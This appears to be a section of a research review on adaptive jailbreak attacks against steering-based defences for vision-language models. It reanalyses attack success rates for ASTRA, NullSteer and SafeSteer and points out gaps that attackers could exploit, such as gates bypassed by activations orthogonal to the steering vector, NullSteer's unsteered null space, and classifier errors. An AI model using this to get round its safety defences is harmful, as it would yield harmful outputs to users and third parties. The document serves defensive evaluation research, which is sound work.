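Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks shows only how well it stops those attacks. If it stops 95 of 100 images, the measured attack success rate is 5%, but an attacker can look for more images like the five that worked. Security depends on the success rate of the best available attack, and results on attacks designed before the defence existed are poor evidence of that rate.

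*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, using any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows. The threat model states what the attacker knows and may change. If the defender later changes the defence, it must face a new attack. ASTRA, for example, would need a new attack if someone rebuilt its steering vector from images that had beaten the old one.

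The same paper suggests taking the most successful attack on each input and averaging those results, instead of reporting only the single attack that does best on average. Suppose one attack gets harmful answers to five of ten requests and a second attack gets harmful answers to the other five. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all ten.

A defence that has passed one adaptive test may still fail a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences for classifiers, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences, and most turned out to add no robustness. They report every defence they had selected, so the thirteen were not chosen because they failed.

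The stronger attacks used only well-known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for another defence, or had optimised a quantity that poorly predicted whether the attack would succeed. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They also conclude that the original tests had not shown the ideas behind the defences to be useful, though they don't dismiss the ideas themselves.

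*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to 12 defences for language models. The defences target jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. None withstood the adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that rely on prompting, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and over 95% with adaptive ones. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario.

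Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its internal states and gradients. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and sees either the probabilities of the possible outputs or just the finished text. They assume that the attacker has ample computing power at every level, because a defence that fails after a day on a GPU cluster is not secure in any strong sense.

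They also found gradient-based attacks unreliable on text, which consists of discrete tokens. Pixel values are much easier to adjust gradually, and methods like PGD have a long record of breaking defences for image classifiers. A PGD test on a vision-language model can therefore be informative if the attack suits the defence and runs long enough.

### ASTRA's white-box test

In Wang and colleagues' adaptive test, the attacker knows every detail of the defence and uses PGD to make 30 images against the defended model. The table compares the result with the earlier tests, in which the attacker had the model's parameters but ignored the defence. The first three columns of figures give jailbreak success rates in per cent, and the last shows how much of the defence's reduction under the earlier attack remains under the adaptive one.

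| Model | ε | Undefended | ASTRA, ordinary attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16/255 | 44.55 | 9.09 | 13.64 | 87% |
| | 32/255 | 47.27 | 13.18 | 13.64 | 99% |
| | 64/255 | 49.09 | 15.46 | 24.55 | 73% |
| | unconstrained | 53.64 | 9.09 | 22.73 | 69% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 16/255 | 51.82 | 4.55 | 30.00 | 46% |
| | 32/255 | 56.36 | 10.91 | 34.55 | 48% |
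| | 64/255 | 55.45 | 13.64 | 32.73 | 54% |
| | unconstrained | 53.64 | 12.43 | 32.73 | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16/255 | 67.27 | 6.06 | 58.16 | 15% |
| | 32/255 | 70.46 | 5.00 | 60.00 | 16% |
| | 64/255 | 71.82 | 18.18 | 59.09 | 24% |
| | unconstrained | 76.36 | 15.45 | 69.09 | 12% |

At ε = 16/255, an attacker who knows the defence raises the defended Qwen2-VL's harmful answers from about 7 in 110 to 64. The undefended model gives 74, so the protection falls from about 61 percentage points to about 9. The remaining gap of ten answers is about 1.4 standard errors, so the result at this strength is compatible with no protection. But the defended model does better at all four attack strengths, so a small effect is probably real.

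On LLaVA-v1.5, about a third of the harmful requests succeed with ASTRA, compared with more than half without it. ASTRA works much better on MiniGPT-4, where the highest success rate is 24.55%, the same as the undefended model's rate with ordinary photographs.

The toxicity scores rank the models differently. The table shows these scores in per cent for the undefended model, ASTRA under the ordinary attack and ASTRA under the adaptive attack.

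| Model | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 39.73 / 11.30 / 15.47 | 48.52 / 8.84 / 19.23 | 54.70 / 4.51 / 20.50 | 52.12 / 4.48 / 17.04 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 83.70 / 36.02 / 60.24 | 84.40 / 34.76 / 63.59 | 85.54 / 43.13 / 68.87 | 85.44 / 25.10 / 67.86 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.50 / 15.52 / 24.56 | 51.62 / 5.45 / 24.21 | 55.59 / 2.39 / 9.27 | 53.43 / 0.07 / 11.60 |

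Under the adaptive attack, ASTRA keeps most of its effect on Qwen2-VL and MiniGPT-4. It does worst on LLaVA-v1.5, where the attack removes about 50% to 70% of the protection.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA continues to give robust protection "in most cases". They also write that it noticeably outperforms the undefended models, which is true of the average in all 24 comparisons. "Robust" fairly describes the MiniGPT-4 results and perhaps those for toxicity on Qwen2-VL, which together make up half of the comparisons. It does not describe a model that answers a third of harmful requests, still less one that answers 58% to 69% of them. A defender also has to protect a particular model, so an average over three models is of little use to someone who uses Qwen2-VL.

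They describe the attacker's full knowledge of the defence as "often unrealistic". How realistic it is depends on who runs the model. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the steering out, so the defence only matters when a company offers such a model as a service. The attacker can then download the same model and, because ASTRA's code is public, make a similar steering vector, but may not know the exact vector or α. This attacker knows more than the one in the ordinary test and less than the one in the adaptive test, so the success rate on Qwen2-VL could lie anywhere between about 6% and 58%.

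### How strong the attack was

The adaptive results come from one attack, and a better attack could only raise the success rates. The 58.16% success rate on Qwen2-VL is therefore enough to show that a white-box attacker can defeat most of ASTRA's protection. But unless the attack was close to the best possible, the 13.64% rate on MiniGPT-4 doesn't show that ASTRA is robust.

An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and the adaptive attack passes this basic check, scoring higher in all 24 comparisons. On MiniGPT-4 at ε = 32/255, though, the jailbreak rate rises by only 0.46 points, equivalent to half an answer. Full knowledge of the defence should probably increase it by more.

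A second check is to compare attacks with different perturbation limits. Every image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed without a limit, so removing the limit cannot weaken an attacker who searches well. Yet on Qwen2-VL, the adaptive toxicity score falls from 24.56% at 16/255 to 11.60% without a limit. The test has only 100 prompts, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the fall would be about 2.4 standard errors even if the scores varied as widely as possible.

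The search may have stopped too early or settled on poor images at the larger limits. Wang and colleagues give no separate settings for the adaptive attack and do not report whether more computation would have raised the scores. The attack may also have optimised the wrong quantity. PGD raises the probability of chosen toxic texts, but Detoxify scores the model's replies to other prompts, so an image can do better on the first measure while doing worse on the second. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in several earlier tests.

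The defence may also have changed between columns. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the steering vector for each ε in the ordinary tests, but the caption of the adaptive table does not specify whether they did so in the adaptive tests. On Qwen2-VL, α was 7 throughout, so only the vector could have changed. The ordinary toxicity scores on this model also fall as ε grows, from 15.52% to 0.07%, which suggests that the vectors built for larger ε suppress toxic text more strongly. On MiniGPT-4, the ordinary scores fall but the adaptive scores do not, so a change in the defence is a plausible but unproven explanation.

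If the vector used for Qwen2-VL was the same in every column, the best unconstrained attack must score at least 24.56%, and the reported 11.60% is less than half the true figure. If the vector changed, a defender could use the one built from unconstrained images for every input. Assuming a good search, 11.60% would then be an upper limit for the smaller perturbations too. Attacking one fixed defence at all four values of ε would settle the question.

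A simpler check would be to measure the defended model's score on unaltered photographs. An unaltered photograph is within every perturbation limit, so the best adaptive attack must score at least as high. Wang and colleagues do not report this score for toxicity. If it is above 9.27% on Qwen2-VL, the search at ε = 64/255 must have failed.

ASTRA's good results on MiniGPT-4 may be partly due to PGD being a weak attack on that model. At ε = 16/255, PGD raises the undefended jailbreak rate over that for ordinary photographs by 20 percentage points on MiniGPT-4, 38 on LLaVA-v1.5 and 67 on Qwen2-VL. ASTRA's loss of protection rises in the same order, from 13% to 54% to 85%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but trying a different attack on MiniGPT-4 would help test this explanation.

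The test also gives the attacker only one attempt per request. Wang and colleagues pair each prompt with a random image from the set of 30, but a real attacker could try several. If each attempt had an independent 13.64% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 77% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because the attempts are not independent: some requests are harder than others, and similar images tend to fail together. Reporting the share of requests that succeed with at least one of the 30 images would show how much lower.

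If the adaptive test followed the same design as the ordinary one, its images were not tailored to particular requests either. Success rates without the defence were higher in the transfer test, where the attacker tailored the images to the test requests. Someone with a single harmful request in mind would be more like the attacker in the transfer test.

### NullSteer and SafeSteer

Zhu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence, including its steering vectors and coefficients. They tested only MiniGPT-4. At ε = 64/255, NullSteer reduced the jailbreak rate from 49.1% to 19.3% under the adaptive attack, compared with 13.58% under the ordinary one, so about 84% of the reduction remained.

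ASTRA's jailbreak rate under adaptive attack at the same strength is 24.55%. If the test used the same 110 prompts, the gap between ASTRA and NullSteer is about six answers, or just under one standard error. Zhu and colleagues report that NullSteer had the lower jailbreak rate at every value of ε, so some advantage is plausible. But the comparison is fair only if the attacks on the two defences were equally strong, which is hard to check because the paper refers readers to its supplement for the PGD settings and the supplement does not list them.

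The choice of model is a larger problem. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the test validates NullSteer's stability in "the most challenging white-box setting". The attacker does have the most challenging kind of knowledge, but the test used MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA also kept most of its protection. If Wang and colleagues had tested only MiniGPT-4, ASTRA would have looked robust too. Qwen2-VL would be a much harder test for NullSteer, which learns from the same kind of PGD images as ASTRA. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that steering defences on Qwen2-VL, including NullSteer, were less robust when the same harmful requests took other forms.

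Zeng and colleagues state that they tested SafeSteer against adaptive attacks and refer to appendix E for the results. Their main text gives no figures from the test and does not describe what the attacker knew, so it cannot be used to compare SafeSteer with ASTRA or NullSteer on resistance to adaptive attacks. The low success rates in the main tables come from attacks that other researchers designed before SafeSteer existed. Some of these are white-box attacks, which here means that the attacker knows the parameters of the vision-language model, such as LLaVA-v1.5, but may know nothing about SafeSteer's classifier.

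The classifier would be the most important part to include in such a test, because the safety prefix, the steering vector and its variable strength all depend on it. If it misjudges an attack, the defence removes the prefix and reverses the steering. Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that defeating one or two components was often enough to break complex defences for classifiers.

The prefix may also be less reliable than the fixed tests suggest. It provides most of SafeSteer's protection, and RAS likewise depends mainly on a safety instruction and an image description. Nasr and colleagues tested one prompting defence designed specifically against jailbreaks, which uses a prompt optimised against known attacks. Their adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. That defence protects text-only models and uses a different kind of prompt, so the figures do not apply to SafeSteer.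 But they are a reason not to rely on the prefix as a backup if the steering fails.

### What each kind of gate leaves exposed

Conditioning the steering on the input protects harmless requests, but it also lets the attacker influence the steering through the choice of input. If a harmful input keeps g, the number that sets the steering strength, near zero, the model is barely steered. An attack can also succeed when g is large, if the model still gives the harmful answer despite the steering. The published adaptive tests don't separate these two kinds of failure. Reporting g for the successful images would separate them and show whether the way g is set or the steering vector needs improving.

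ASTRA's gate depends only on the cosine between the calibrated activation and v, so it does not protect against harmful inputs whose activations have little or no component along v. Such inputs exist if the model can produce a harmful answer in more than one way, and ASTRA's weak results against printed words on Qwen2-VL suggest that it can. The steering also weakens as the cosine falls, so an attack can avoid most of it without reducing the cosine to zero.

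NullSteer's gate has a different blind spot. It guarantees that any activation in the span of the harmless sample gets no steering, even if the input is harmful. Enlarging the harmless sample protects more ordinary questions but also enlarges this unsteered region. The learned map adds to the region. With 96 harmful activations, the map responds to at most 96 directions, so an activation in a 4,096-dimensional space can change along at least 4,000 independent directions without affecting the steering.

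This count somewhat overstates the danger, because an attacker can reach only the activations that some permitted image produces, and only some of those lead to harmful answers. Only experiments can show how many activations meet both conditions. NullSteer's result suggests that PGD did not easily find such activations on MiniGPT-4, whereas ASTRA's result on Qwen2-VL shows that a large unprotected region can be easy to reach.

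A gate with a trained classifier, as in SafeSteer and AutoSteer, can use more of the activation than a single cosine similarity can. But the classifier is a neural network that makes its own errors, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were all attempts to make classifiers resist inputs designed to cause errors. Accuracy on a benchmark does not measure this resistance.

RAS judges an input by the first three tokens of a trial reply, so it can miss harmful requests whose trial replies do not open like refusals. Park and colleagues showed this weakness with a fixed instruction about how to begin the answer. They had not optimised the instruction against RAS, so their result does not show how well an adaptive attacker could do.

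L2S and SPO-VLM have no separate gate that an attacker could close to prevent steering. SPO-VLM applies the same vector to every input, so an attack can succeed only if the model still gives the harmful answer under the full shift. L2S predicts its vector from the input, so the attacker has some influence over the vector's direction and length. The lack of a gate does not prove that either method is robust, and fixed steering also shifts harmless inputs, which gates were meant to prevent.

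A compromise would be to set a minimum value for g, so that every input received some steering. An attacker could then weaken the defence only down to that minimum, but the model would lose a small, constant amount of utility on harmless inputs. Running an adaptive test and measuring MM-Vet scores at several minimum values would show how much robustness the defence gains for each point of utility lost.
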